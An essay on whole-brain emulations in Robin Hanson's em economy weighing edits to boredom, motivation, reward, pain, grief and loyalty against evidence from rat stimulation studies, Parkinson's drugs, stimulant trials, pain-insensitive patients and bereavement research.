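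Yudkowsky argues that a mind needs to explore only as long as exploring is worthwhile, in answer to the objection that any sensible mind has to try new things to find the good ones. Suppose the best experience a mind knows is worth 10 points an hour, and it has a million hours left. Trying something new takes an hour and might reveal an experience worth 10.1 points an hour. The search is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one in 10,000. Below that, the mind does best by repeating the best experience it knows for the rest of its life. A longer future makes it search for longer, but it still stops if new discoveries become rare enough.

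Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes aliens who all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever made, over and over, while unconscious machines look for a better one. He doesn't think people should tire of everything. He considers breathing too basic to be boring and thinking too general, but says people want novelty in between, in what they learn and do. Hanson commented that many people seem happy to keep winning in the same way for years, and that those who want a new car may really want the status. But such lives are less repetitive than they look, since few of these people would watch the same film every night.

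Yudkowsky's argument holds only for a mind that is free to do what it likes. But ems would have to earn a living in an economy where jobs change within weeks, and a worker who kept replaying one perfect hour would soon be unable to pay for her hardware. His worry applies better to those who no longer have to compete, such as a clan that had won control of most resources and had already edited boredom out of its members.

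### Boredom lowered only at work

A worker whose boredom drops only during her shift seems to escape the argument. She may check invoices contentedly for 12 hours and then want a new book, a new city and a debate with her friends. She still values novelty, and could say after work that a life of nothing but checking invoices would be a poor one. Many people already come close to this when they lose themselves in repetitive work such as knitting.

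*against against boredom*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that removing boredom would improve how people feel at the expense of their well-being, and that it would be unnecessary in a world full of interesting things. The second point holds for the auditor's evenings, since virtual surroundings are easy to create, but not for the auditor's work, because somebody still has to check the invoices.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. The first is that the auditor can't judge at work whether her shift should end. She would be content to continue, so she would depend on a clock that her employer sets. The second is competition. Four hours of leisure in every 24 would take up a sixth of her computing, and an employer who had already made her content with repetition at work could save some of that by extending the edit into her evenings. Each extension might be small and profitable, but together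 they would leave a mind close to the one Yudkowsky describes.

Resets could have a similar effect without any edit. The auditor's thousandth spur remembers none of the earlier spurs' invoices, so she is no more bored than the first, and her desire for novelty is intact. Only someone who looks at the whole clan can see that thousands of spurs have started from the same good morning.

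## Tuning motivation

Lowering the auditor's boredom would make her less inclined to stop checking invoices, but not eager to start. Her employer could go further and change what she wants and how badly she wants it. Hanson's book and Alexander's review of it describe several such edits.

### The proposed edits

Amphetamines such as Adderall already help people concentrate. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander argues that their main drawbacks, addiction and damage to health, would hardly matter for a mind that has no body and can be reloaded. He therefore sees no reason why employers wouldn't dose every worker all the time, targeting only the brain regions that produce concentration. If an em started thinking about philosophy while drafting a contract, his employer would raise the dose.

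Hanson suggests that ems may suppress their sexuality, since sex takes time and attention and they don't need it to reproduce. He imagines tweaks that work like castration, perhaps temporary ones that the em can switch on and off. Other tweaks might weaken the desire for romance without reducing output, and he thinks many of the most productive ems might accept them. By a rough calculation (not his), an em who works 12 hours a day and moves one hour from courtship to work would produce about 8% more. This gain wouldn't apply to an hour-long spur, which has no courtship time to give up.

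The most drastic proposal is "wireheading", or stimulating the brain's reward system directly, without any achievement. Surgeons can do this with electrodes, and in an emulation it would take a line of code. Alexander thinks that if ems controlled the stimulation themselves, questions about their leisure would become irrelevant, because they could feel as good at work as anywhere else. He is much more worried about employers controlling it.

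### A switch in the employer's hand

Hanson expects little slavery among ems because he thinks the rule of law would be strong, free workers produce more than slaves, and an employer gains little by owning a worker if he can hire one for the cost of her hardware. Alexander replies that slavery is far less abject than having someone else control your reward centre. A slave can still hate her master, daydream, and plan to escape, but an employer who controlled the auditor's reward and kept her on stimulants could leave her wanting to think only about invoices.

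Hanson's reasons for doubting that emulated workers would be enslaved offer little protection to a worker whose reward can be controlled by a switch. A law against owning people might still allow a contract in which she gives someone else control of the switch. Slaves presumably produce less because they work grudgingly, but the switch would make her willing. Although owning her would save little on wages, controlling her reward could get more work out of the same hardware.

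Employers might not need the switch if they chose the right minds. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, notes that digital workers might live much like slaves and that employers might select them for liking it. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, suggests a safeguard, an "escape hatch" that would let emulations end their lives if those lives became worse than death. But the auditor would use it only if she wanted to leave, and her employer would control that desire too.

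### What rats and patients did with the lever

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and put each rat in a box with a lever that switched on a brief current. When the electrode was in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, although it gave them no food. They mostly stopped once the experimenters cut off the current. Aryeh Routtenberg later gave hungry rats a short time each day to press for food or for stimulation, and some chose stimulation until they starved.

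People have behaved less uniformly. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, gave patients a belt with several buttons, each connected to a different electrode. He said that people did not stimulate themselves constantly unless they were depressed. One depressed young man pressed his button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when Heath's team took it away. The team was stimulating his reward system to try to make him heterosexual.

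In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode implanted to relieve chronic pain. She used it to stimulate herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

An em who behaved like her would soon lose her job. In *Embracing competitive developments*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene argues that emulation would let minds experiment with their own reward functions, but that human intelligence may be so finely balanced that most changes would endanger survival. He thinks minds without a fixed purpose might become passive, kill themselves, or lose out to minds that want resources. Employers would therefore prefer workers who had no switch, or whose switch worked only after they finished a task. Under competition, ems given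 control of their own reward could easily lose that control to employers. Heath's remark allows for a better outcome, in which contented ems keep their reward at a moderate level and go back to work, but nobody has tested this over a working life.

### Patients who started to gamble

Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and motivation. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Few treatments come closer to permanently increasing motivation.

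In the DOMINION study, researchers interviewed 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada about gambling, sex, shopping and eating. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, they picked patients at random during scheduled clinic visits, and a manufacturer supported the study. They found that 13.6% of the patients had at least one compulsive disorder. MDedge, a medical news site, gave these rates from an early conference poster:

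| Disorder | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Younger patients, for instance, are at greater risk of these disorders and are also more likely to get agonists. But *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Papay and Siderowf, 2013) found no difference in the rates of such symptoms between newly diagnosed, untreated patients and healthy people. The behaviour also often fades when patients reduce the drug or stop taking it. The drugs therefore probably caused much of the excess.

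The survey counted only the patients who had a disorder at the time. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German guideline, cites a French study in which 46% of patients on agonists developed such a disorder within five years. In another group of patients, half of those affected had no symptoms for at least 23 months after starting the drug. An employer who tested a similar edit for an hour, or even a month, would miss most of the harm. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed could live through 23 months in 17 hours, but at a dollar per subjective hour this would cost about $17,000 per copy.

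One explanation of these disorders supports Alexander's idea of confining an edit to particular regions. Early Parkinson's disease damages the upper part of the striatum, which helps control movement, more than the lower part, which is involved in reward. A dose that restores movement may therefore overload the healthier reward region. An engineer could raise dopamine only where the patient lacked it. But making the auditor work harder would probably require editing the reward region itself, where these compulsions seem to arise.

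Dopamine drugs also affect what people learn from. In laboratory tasks, untreated Parkinson's patients learn normally from punishments but poorly from rewards, and dopamine agonists reverse this pattern. An emulated auditor with a similar edit might learn a lot from the frauds she caught but little from the ones she missed.

### More effort and worse solutions

Stimulants are closer than Parkinson's drugs to what Alexander proposes, and researchers have tested them on healthy people. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 adults aged 18 to 35 single doses of methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine (the main ingredient of Adderall), modafinil and a placebo, in four sessions at least a week apart. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which one was being given.

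In each session, the volunteers solved eight "knapsack" problems twice each, in which they had to choose the most valuable set of items that fit within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, and one item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth $66, while two others weigh 5 kilograms and are worth $50 each. Taking the item with the most value per kilogram first gives $66 and leaves no room for anything else, but the other two together are worth $100. Larger problems need a systematic search, as many real planning tasks do.

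Volunteers solved about half the problems, and the drugs had no significant effect on that share. The average value of their solutions fell slightly. But they worked much longer, and Good Morning America reported an increase of about 50% on methylphenidate. They also moved items in and out of the knapsack six or seven more times per problem on methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine. Modafinil had smaller effects on time and moves, which could have been chance. The volunteers were trying harder but searching more randomly. Each move added less value than on placebo, and the first full knapsack they tried had less in common with the best one.

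The drugs did the most harm to the best performers. People who gained more than average from each move on placebo tended to gain less than average on each of the drugs, while weaker performers tended to improve. If the top scores were partly luck, those people would fall back towards the average in a later session, but not usually below it. An em economy would consist almost entirely of copies of top performers, the people these drugs seem most likely to harm. Taking 50% longer to solve the same share of problems means solving a third fewer per hour, a far larger loss than the 5% that could put a mind out of work.

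Alexander can reply that these were single, fairly high doses that affected the whole brain. The task also penalizes random searching, and Bowman and colleagues note that similar drugs have slightly improved performance where outcomes depend on chance. Stimulants may also suit dull work. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, a 2025 review, cites research in which methylphenidate raised students' interest in monotonous tasks such as math exercises. However, *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites an analysis of several trials that found some effect of methylphenidate on memory but no significant improvement in attention.

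A firm that measured output properly would reject an edit with the effects that Bowman's team found and keep searching for a better one. Simple tests of memory and reaction time might mislead it, though, because the volunteers' scores on them did not predict how the drugs would affect their knapsack solutions.

### Wanting, liking and endorsing

Wanting something and enjoying it depend on partly separate systems in the brain. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues measured rats' enjoyment by their facial expressions, since rats lick their lips when they taste sugar. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine still licked their lips when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, but they made no effort to get food. Rats with extra dopamine worked harder for sugar without seeming to enjoy it more.

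Enjoyment seems harder to increase than craving. It depends on opioid signals in several small "hotspots", and suppressing the signals in one can cancel an increase in another. An engineer who searches for edits that make workers try harder may therefore find one that increases craving well before she finds one that increases enjoyment.

People now rate their happiness at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but Bostrom thinks this is a poor guide to how emulated workers would feel, because engineers could easily adjust an emulation's mood and employers would choose whichever mood was most productive. That might be "joyful eagerness" or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. He imagines a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break will be her death, 49 years away. Berridge's rats suggest that a worker could also feel neither joy nor dread and keep reaching for the next invoice because she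 craves it.

Endorsing a desire means approving of it on reflection. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving would not move him to act. Portenoy's patient was in this position when she asked her family to take the device away. Some people on Parkinson's drugs develop "punding", in which they sort objects or take things apart for hours to no purpose. Estimates of how many are affected range from 1.4% of patients in general to 14% of those on higher doses.

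Suppose an edit makes the auditor crave checking invoices. She asks for another batch whenever she finishes one, which shows that she wants it. She may feel no pleasure in the work, and if her employer turned the edit off and told her she had spent ten years this way, she might say that she would rather have been a teacher. An employer who asks her every hour whether she wants to continue learns only about her craving. He would also have to ask her whether she enjoys the work, and ask her with the edit off whether she would accept it again.

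The auditor may give conflicting answers before and after she is edited. The blog post *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* points out that someone who refuses wireheading beforehand may, once it has started, refuse even more strongly to have it stopped. When the edit is a craving, there is good reason to trust the earlier answer, because cravings make people ask for more whether or not it is good for them. Some patients who stop dopamine agonists have anxiety, panic attacks and cravings, so the auditor might need time without the edit before her answer meant much.

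Whether an edit is acceptable depends on more than enjoyment. A novelist who wants to finish her book might choose a joyless compulsion to write for a month, and if she can stop it, she has little to complain about. The auditor's case is worse because she would not choose the invoices. Asking her would no longer be a safeguard if an edit also changed what she endorses, for example by making her devoted to her employer.

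### Whether competition removes love and leisure

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked whether activities such as love, humour, games and art would remain useful. They helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but under free competition the most successful minds might do nothing but repetitive drudgery. In another of his scenarios, people buy one mental skill after another from specialist programs until the economy runs with nobody conscious in it. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) lists our inability to become such "mindless outsourcers" among the limits that protect human nature for now.

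Alexander reaches a similar conclusion using the example of one company. A firm that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm and its chief executive with a better one. Banks replace its shareholders, and trucks carrying materials for other firms replace its customers. Each step is profitable, but by the end no human wants anything the firm produces. He expects a similar process with ems, with employers editing them until they "would no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay".

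In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson defends breaks and wandering minds by arguing that human habits and mental abilities exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so employers would do better to repair and repurpose them than to discard them. He includes love and sex, which help people form and maintain relationships. Bostrom had already answered a similar argument about happiness, arguing that what helped hunter-gatherers on the African savanna may not help modified emulations in virtual offices.

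Sotala mentions an experiment that illustrates the problem, although he applies it to artificial intelligence. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman kept a virus's RNA in test tubes with everything it needed for copying. Shorter strands copied faster, and after 74 transfers to fresh tubes the RNA had lost more than four-fifths of its length. The lost genes had been useful when the virus had to infect cells, but in the test tubes they only slowed copying. Whether em workers would lose love in the same way depends on how much they still need to win one another's trust. Hanson's ems work in teams and deal with clients, so at first they would probably need trust a good deal.

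The stimulant experiment supports Hanson on one point, that forcing up effort can damage the judgement that made a worker valuable. It doesn't show that every such edit would do so, and the drugs were far cruder than the edits researchers might find through thousands of trials on copies. A commenter on Hanson's post argues that the incentive to keep looking would be strong. Researchers who altered an em to do the same work with 10% less processing, and charged 5% of its wages for the licence, could collect 5% of a whole industry's wages until somebody beat them. The evidence on dopamine doesn't show whether people with less romantic desire do better work, so the disagreement about love rests on arguments about evolution.

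Hanson also says that most of the people we admire are workaholics. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a life of work has no value. But a surgeon who stays late usually wants to be there, approves of wanting it, and can go home. Her example does little to defend letting employers set what their workers want. No experiment could decide how much this difference matters, because it is a question about what makes a life good.

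The evidence bears even less on the argument about consciousness. Alexander is unsure what it would mean for ems to be conscious if they never thought about anything except their tasks. Hanson doubts that "thoughtless workers" would be the most productive in the early em era. Bowman's volunteers did worse when they searched less systematically, which fits Hanson's claim about thought, but people don't assume that a program feels anything because it searches systematically. Bostrom expects the danger to come later, as repeated changes make minds less like brains. He suggests that even pleasure and pain might disappear if an explicit list of goals motivated workers better.

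Hanson and Bostrom are partly talking about different periods. Hanson offers no long-term assurances and accepts that people may reasonably worry about what they will lose. Bostrom is concerned with where competition eventually leads, and he wants somebody to be able to intervene if things go badly. Biological humans would have little time to intervene, since most ems would live much faster than they do.

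## Removing grief and suffering

Employers would edit emulations' desires to get more work out of them. An emulation might also ask for an edit to stop her own suffering. Engineers could reduce it in at least four ways, which people often discuss as if they were one.

### Four ways to suffer less

Engineers could block the auditor's pain signals, so that she never feels a burn. They could let the signals through but remove the unpleasantness, so that she feels the burn but doesn't mind it. They could raise her usual mood, so that she still has better and worse days but feels better on all of them. Or they could weaken her attachment to a particular person, or the emotional force of the memories behind it, so that losing that person matters less to her.

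These edits leave different things intact. Blocking pain signals doesn't remove grief, so a woman who can't feel a burn can still be heartbroken. If she feels pain without minding it, she still knows where the damage is, but she may do nothing about it. Raising her mood needn't alter her beliefs or preferences, although her feelings may no longer match events. Weakening an attachment could change whom she loves without affecting her pain, mood or factual memory.

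### People who don't feel pain

Some people are born unable to feel pain. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* explains that in one form, mutations disable a sodium channel that damage-sensing nerve cells need to fire. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the wounds. At four she broke a bone in her foot, but because she showed no pain, doctors mistook the redness for an infection and did not X-ray the foot for weeks. By five she had learned, through teaching and reasoning, to stop biting her fingers.

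Injuries help to shorten the lives of children born unable to feel pain, according to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*. Careful medical attention can lengthen their lives, Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues note in their 2024 case study, *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues described a boy in Pakistan who walked on burning coals and put knives through his arms as street theatre. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof.

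An emulation in a virtual office has no body to injure, so blocking her pain signals would carry little of this danger. If she operated a robot, an alarm could partly replace pain. The British girl protected her fingers without feeling pain in them, which suggests that a warning needn't hurt, but she had no such warning for her foot.

Pain asymbolia is a rarer condition, usually caused by damage to a brain region called the insula. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who could recognise a painful stimulus but did not pull away properly or show the usual distress. Some patients with the condition smile or laugh when a doctor pricks them. The philosopher Nikola Grahek argued from such cases that people can feel pain without finding it unpleasant. Another philosopher, Colin Klein, argues that these patients have lost a more basic capacity to care about their own bodies.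 If he is right, engineers who tried to remove only the unpleasantness of pain might also remove the concern that makes people look after themselves.

### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, came to researchers' attention at 66, when she needed almost no pain relief after an operation on her hand. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) report her case, without naming her, in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*. After a hip replacement a year earlier, she had rated her pain at zero out of ten, apart from a single score of one. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled it, and very hot chilli peppers gave her a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also had long-standing memory lapses, such as losing words mid-sentence.

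Cameron has both a common genetic variant that weakens the gene FAAH and a rare deletion just beyond it, in a stretch of DNA that the researchers named FAAH-OUT. FAAH codes for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a molecule made by the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four other people, and about three times as much of two related molecules. Her son has the deletion without the common variant, and he is only partly insensitive to pain.

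In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues made the same deletion in human kidney cells, which cut FAAH activity by about half. In skin cells from Cameron, 797 genes were at least twice as active as in cells from four other women, and 348 were at most half as active. One of the more active genes, BDNF, has antidepressant effects. Data from one patient aren't enough to tell how many of these differences come from the mutations, since any two people's cells differ. But other studies have linked low FAAH activity to reduced anxiety and poorer short-term memory in animals, so her calm and forgetfulness may well have the same cause as her painlessness.

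Cameron's case suggests that a narrow edit would be difficult, because a change that reduces pain may also reduce fear and disturb memory. It also shows that someone can live for decades with very little pain or anxiety and still marry, bring up children and stay active. No drug that blocks the enzyme her mutations affect has yet been approved for patients, and one caused a fatal brain illness in a trial, which researchers later traced to the drug's effects on other targets. Cameron has had her mutations since conception, whereas a drug changes an adult brain, as an edit to an emulation would.

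### Pearce's case for designing suffering out

The British philosopher David Pearce has argued since his online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that people should abolish suffering in all sentient life. In an interview, *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Raal, 2025), he describes present human experience as running from −10 to +10, with zero as neutral, and imagines redesigned people whose experience runs from +70 to +100. Their feelings would still vary, with "dips" to warn them of damage or failure, but their worst moments would feel far better than anyone's best moments do now.

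A simple formula (not Pearce's) shows how the warnings could be preserved. Suppose engineers replace every feeling h with 85 + 1.5h, so the old −10 becomes 70 and the old +10 becomes 100. An evening with her partner that the auditor used to rate +6 now feels like 94, and a quarrel she rated −4 feels like 79. She still strongly prefers the evening. If she chooses by comparing average feelings, she will make the same choices between such experiences as before, including choices that involve risk.

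The formula changes her answer only when she compares an experience with something outside the scale, such as no longer existing. If not existing counts as zero, a life stuck at −8 used to be worse than deletion. The same life now feels like 73, so she would never ask to end it, however badly her employer treated her. Brains also may not work on a single scale. The Parkinson's patients showed that a drug can push learning from rewards and learning from punishments in opposite directions.

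Pearce rejects the common objection that nobody can appreciate joy without suffering. People with lifelong chronic pain suffer without any happiness to compare it with, so he argues that happy people shouldn't need misery for contrast. He also notes that depression usually drains life of meaning. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* compares the belief that emotional pain is indispensable with nineteenth-century objections to painless childbirth, including one from a professor of obstetrics who called labour pains "desirable". The comparison is fair in that people defend familiar pain too readily, but labour pain isn't about anything in the way that grief is about a person.

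His main test is to imagine meeting aliens who have lived happily for generations without suffering. He doubts that more than a tiny fraction of people would urge them to bring it back, and concludes that attachment to suffering is mostly a bias in favour of how things are. He is sceptical of brain emulation and doesn't propose uploading as the way to end suffering. He thinks that no digital computer will ever be a unified, conscious mind, so in his view an emulated auditor would have no grief to remove.

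### What quick recovery suggests about love

In *Love and Death*, Moller (2007) imagines the "Super-resilient", another species or a group of modified humans who love their spouses and would risk their lives for them. But when a spouse dies suddenly, they shrug, check what is on television and remarry within weeks. Most people find this disturbing, although the Super-resilient suffer less than we do.

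Pearce's aliens would still have a dip in mood after a death, which could be deep and long by their standards, while the Super-resilient have none. People may therefore care more that a loss affects someone's mood than that it hurts. If so, raising the auditor's mood would be far less objectionable than stopping her grief.

Moller's philosophical argument starts from psychology, especially the work of George Bonanno. In 2002 Bonanno and colleagues reported on older people whom researchers had followed from before a spouse's death until 18 months after it. About 46% had few symptoms of depression throughout, 11% became depressed and recovered, and 16% still had severe symptoms at the end. Another 8% were depressed throughout, and 10% were depressed before the death and improved after it. In 2016 Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar, using German survey data, found that the share of people classed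 as resilient depended heavily on statistical assumptions. Low depression scores also don't show that grief has ended. Moller mentions that some people report grieving for a long time while their general happiness hardly changes.

Moller doesn't conclude from quick recovery that widows and widowers never loved their spouses, since people who fail to get tenure also recover much faster than they expect, and they certainly wanted tenure. He thinks quick recovery is regrettable for two other reasons. First, it suggests we matter less to our partners than we believed. A baseball player's importance to her team depends partly on how it would do without her, and by the same reasoning we matter less to a spouse who would soon be happy with someone else. Second, emotions help us perceive value, so someone who no longer feels a great loss no longer fully grasps it. He doesn't say that people should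 grieve for longer, because deep, unending grief would be terrible and recovery may well be best overall.

Aaron Smuts, in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, agrees that recovery should trouble us, but for the simpler reason that we will stop caring about the person we loved. *Love, Grief, and Resilience* (2023) defends resilience against both of them. *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*, an essay in Psyche, separates two points of view that this debate tends to mix. Someone designing a creature would give it some grief, so that it could keep friends, but not endless grief. The creature itself, when it grieves, is thinking about the dead person, and its own recovery is irrelevant to that.

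In an em economy, that designer would exist and might be the widow's employer. He would then have a financial reason to shorten her grief, unrelated to the man she is grieving for.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi thinks Moller is right to find something regrettable in recovery but wrong about what grief is. For him, grief is a long process of emotional attention to a loss, and it can include anger, fear and even joy. People grieve for those they have built part of their identity around, so a death forces them to work out what the relationship is now and who they are without it. The self-knowledge they gain makes grief worth having, although it hurts. Cholbi can answer the objection that a widow who learns about herself has her mind on the wrong person, because she needn't be looking for self-knowledge to gain it.

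His account gives the auditor a way to judge edits. An edit that eases her pain while letting her keep thinking about the loss might do her little harm, but one that removes the loss from her mind would leave her unable to find out what the person she lost had been to her.

### Blunted memories

*Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, discusses drugs that weaken a memory's emotional force. Larry Cahill and colleagues showed volunteers slides with either a dull story or a tragic one. Two weeks later, volunteers normally remembered the tragic story far better. Those who had taken propranolol, which blocks the action of stress hormones, found the tragic story just as sad at the time but later remembered it no better than the dull one.

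Roger Pitman and colleagues then gave propranolol to emergency patients, most of them from car accidents, within six hours of the event and for ten more days. After a month, they had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress than patients on a placebo. After three months, the two groups had similar symptoms, but the propranolol patients still had weaker physical reactions to reminders of the event. Researchers have since found such effects hard to repeat.

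The Council accepts that some memories are so crushing that relieving them would restore a normal life. But it worries that a man who witnesses a murder and takes such a drug may later say that he was there and it wasn't so terrible. He would remember every fact but lose his sense of how bad it was. Similarly, the Council says that mourners who suffer less than they should risk giving the dead less significance than they deserve. "Nothing hurts only if nothing matters," it writes. This is too strong as a general claim, because Cameron felt no pain from wounds that mattered. It is more plausible for grief, where the hurt is largely a response to how much the person mattered.

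The Council's practical objection is that the drug works only soon after the event, before anyone knows who will recover unaided. Emulation would remove this difficulty, because the auditor's employer could save a copy of her an hour after her loss, let another copy live through the next year, and edit the saved copy only if the other did badly. At 1,000 times human speed, the year would take less than nine hours. But the copy who lived through it would be a real person, and she might not accept being replaced by the edited one.

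The Council also notes that a wrongdoer might want to dull his victim's sense that he has wronged her. An employer who could delete a worker's partner would have this motive.

### When doctors treat grief as an illness

In 2022 the American Psychiatric Association added prolonged grief disorder to its diagnostic manual. Adults qualify only if the death was at least a year ago. Nearly every day for the past month, they must have longed for the dead person or thought about them constantly. They must also have at least three of eight other symptoms, such as disbelief about the death, emotional numbness, intense loneliness and a feeling that part of themselves has died. The grief must impair their lives and go beyond what their culture expects. The World Health Organization's definition requires only six months since the death. A common estimate is that about one in ten bereaved adults develops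 the condition, though studies define it differently.

Cholbi opposes treating grief itself as a mental disorder, and the time limits for diagnosing prolonged grief disorder are partly conventional. A fast emulation would reach the one-year mark within one of her biological doctor's working days. But the diagnosis does mark a real difference in suffering, because most bereaved people improve without treatment and those who meet its criteria tend not to.

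Drugs have so far done little for prolonged grief. In a trial that Katherine Shear and colleagues published in 2016, 395 adults received either the antidepressant citalopram or a placebo, and half of each group also had grief therapy. About 83% of those who had therapy with a placebo responded, compared with 55% on a placebo alone. Adding citalopram to the therapy raised the response rate only to 84%, although it reduced symptoms of depression. Citalopram without therapy had a 69% response rate, a gain over placebo that could have been chance. In the therapy, people retell the story of the death, so the treatment that worked involved attending to their loss, which fits Cholbi's account. An edit that merely raised the auditor's mood might leave her longing unchanged.

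Another group, at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, designed a trial of naltrexone, an addiction treatment. The group hypothesized that prolonged grief resembles a craving for the dead person. Naltrexone might reduce the craving by weakening the bond itself, which is a reason for caution. Tristen Inagaki and colleagues found that healthy volunteers felt less socially connected while taking it.

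### Three edits for one widow

Suppose the auditor has lived for ten subjective years with another emulation, a translator who works for the same firm. When translation stops being profitable, the firm deletes him. A week later, the firm offers her three edits. The first would let her grieve without being bothered by it, much as patients with asymbolia feel pain without being bothered by it. The second would raise her mood as Pearce describes. The third would weaken her attachment to the translator while leaving her memories accurate. The firm doesn't offer to block her pain signals, since that wouldn't relieve her grief.

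The firm starts four copies of her from one saved state, gives three of them one edit each, and leaves the fourth unedited for reference. Nobody could run this experiment today, so the entries below are guesses based on the patients and arguments above.

| Copy | Believes a year later | Feels | Does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | She lost the person she loved most | Probably close to her old mood, with bad days; perhaps still in deep grief | Works as before; keeps his letters and sees his friends |
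| Grieves without minding | The same | A sadness she can describe but that doesn't trouble her | Works normally; means to see his friends but rarely does |
| Raised mood | The same | Cheerful, and less so when she thinks of him | Works normally; talks about him often and easily |
| Weakened attachment | She used to live with a translator | Very little about him | Works normally; finds her old letters embarrassing |

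All four have their facts right. The copy with the weakened attachment could give a more accurate account of the ten years than the unedited one, because she is not tempted to idealise him. But she is the only one who would no longer say she had lost someone she loves, and Smuts's objection fits her best. If the firm asked whether she was glad of the edit, she would sincerely say yes. A week after the deletion, the unedited auditor would probably have refused that edit and considered the other two, because she wanted the pain to stop but did not want to stop loving him.

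Moller worries that recovering quickly from a loss may show that the person we lost mattered little to us. The cheerful copy's quick recovery is weak evidence of how much the translator mattered to the woman who loved him, because engineers caused it. The reaction of her unedited copy, who had the same ten years, is better evidence.

The edits would also differ in value to the firm. If grief cuts the auditor's output by a fifth for two months, it reduces that year's output by about 3%. If she loses someone this close once in twenty subjective years, the average loss is under 0.2% a year, far less than the 5% advantage that could lose her a job. Firms would have little competitive reason to remove grief from workers who usually recover, and none to remove it from a spur whose saved state predates the loss. They would have more reason to weaken attachments in general, the edit the widow would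 be most likely to refuse, because love takes up working time every day.

### A partner who could come back

The firm may still have a saved copy of the translator from, say, a year before his deletion. If someone ran it, he would love the auditor and remember nine of their ten years. Her only permanent loss would be the last year of their shared history, which she alone would remember. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive a copy every five minutes. In that case she would lose almost nothing, and whether he stayed deleted would depend on whether someone paid for the hardware to run him.

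The case is harder if the only surviving state dates from before they met. The man who wakes has the same humour, voice and habits, but he has never heard of her. In 2003 the philosopher Niko Kolodny argued that the reason for loving someone lies in the relationship, including its history, and not in the person's qualities alone. On that view, this man could become her partner, but she has still lost the one she had. If the translator's clan has other copies at work, she might already be able to meet such men. She could also load her own state from before they met. The ten years would then survive only in records, and neither of them would remember the relationship or have a loss to grieve.

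For living couples, bereavement is a normal part of love. Tillman (2025), in *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*, quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that it is "not the interruption of the dance, but the next figure". If the dead partner's mind is archived, the death is no longer certain, and this might make grief worse. The family therapist Pauline Boss, who studied the wives of soldiers missing in Vietnam, calls a loss that nobody can confirm "ambiguous loss", and found that it often keeps people from moving on. The auditor could spend years saving up to restart the translator. A psychiatrist might count her disbelief in his death as a symptom, although she would have good reason for it.

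Her four copies would respond differently if the firm offered to sell them his saved state. The unedited copy would probably buy it, and so would the cheerful one if the edit had preserved the order of her preferences. The copy who grieves without minding might intend to buy it but never do so, much as patients with asymbolia feel a needle but don't pull their hand away. The copy with the weakened attachment would see no reason to spend the money. If somebody else restarted him, he would come looking for her, and she would recognise him at once but wonder what he wanted.

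## Groups of copies made totally loyal

A firm that could weaken the auditor's love for one man could also strengthen her loyalty to her own copies. Shulman argues that such loyalty would make emulations so productive that those who had it could come to outnumber all others. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Evolution has produced something similar in the cells of a body and in colonies of social insects.

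### What loyalty would be worth

Employers save money by ending tired copies and starting fresh ones, but only if the tired ones don't resist. A spur who cares mainly about her own survival would rather escape, so her employer has to guard her, while a member of a superorganism accepts being ended. Searching for useful edits also depends on this acceptance, because it produces many failed copies that are then deleted.

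Loyalty would also be easy to check. Every copy started from one saved state begins with the same motives, so a clan can test the auditor's loyalty by tempting some of her copies. Shulman suggests psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. A fresh copy remembers no earlier tests, whereas a human employee who has been offered one fake bribe will suspect the next.

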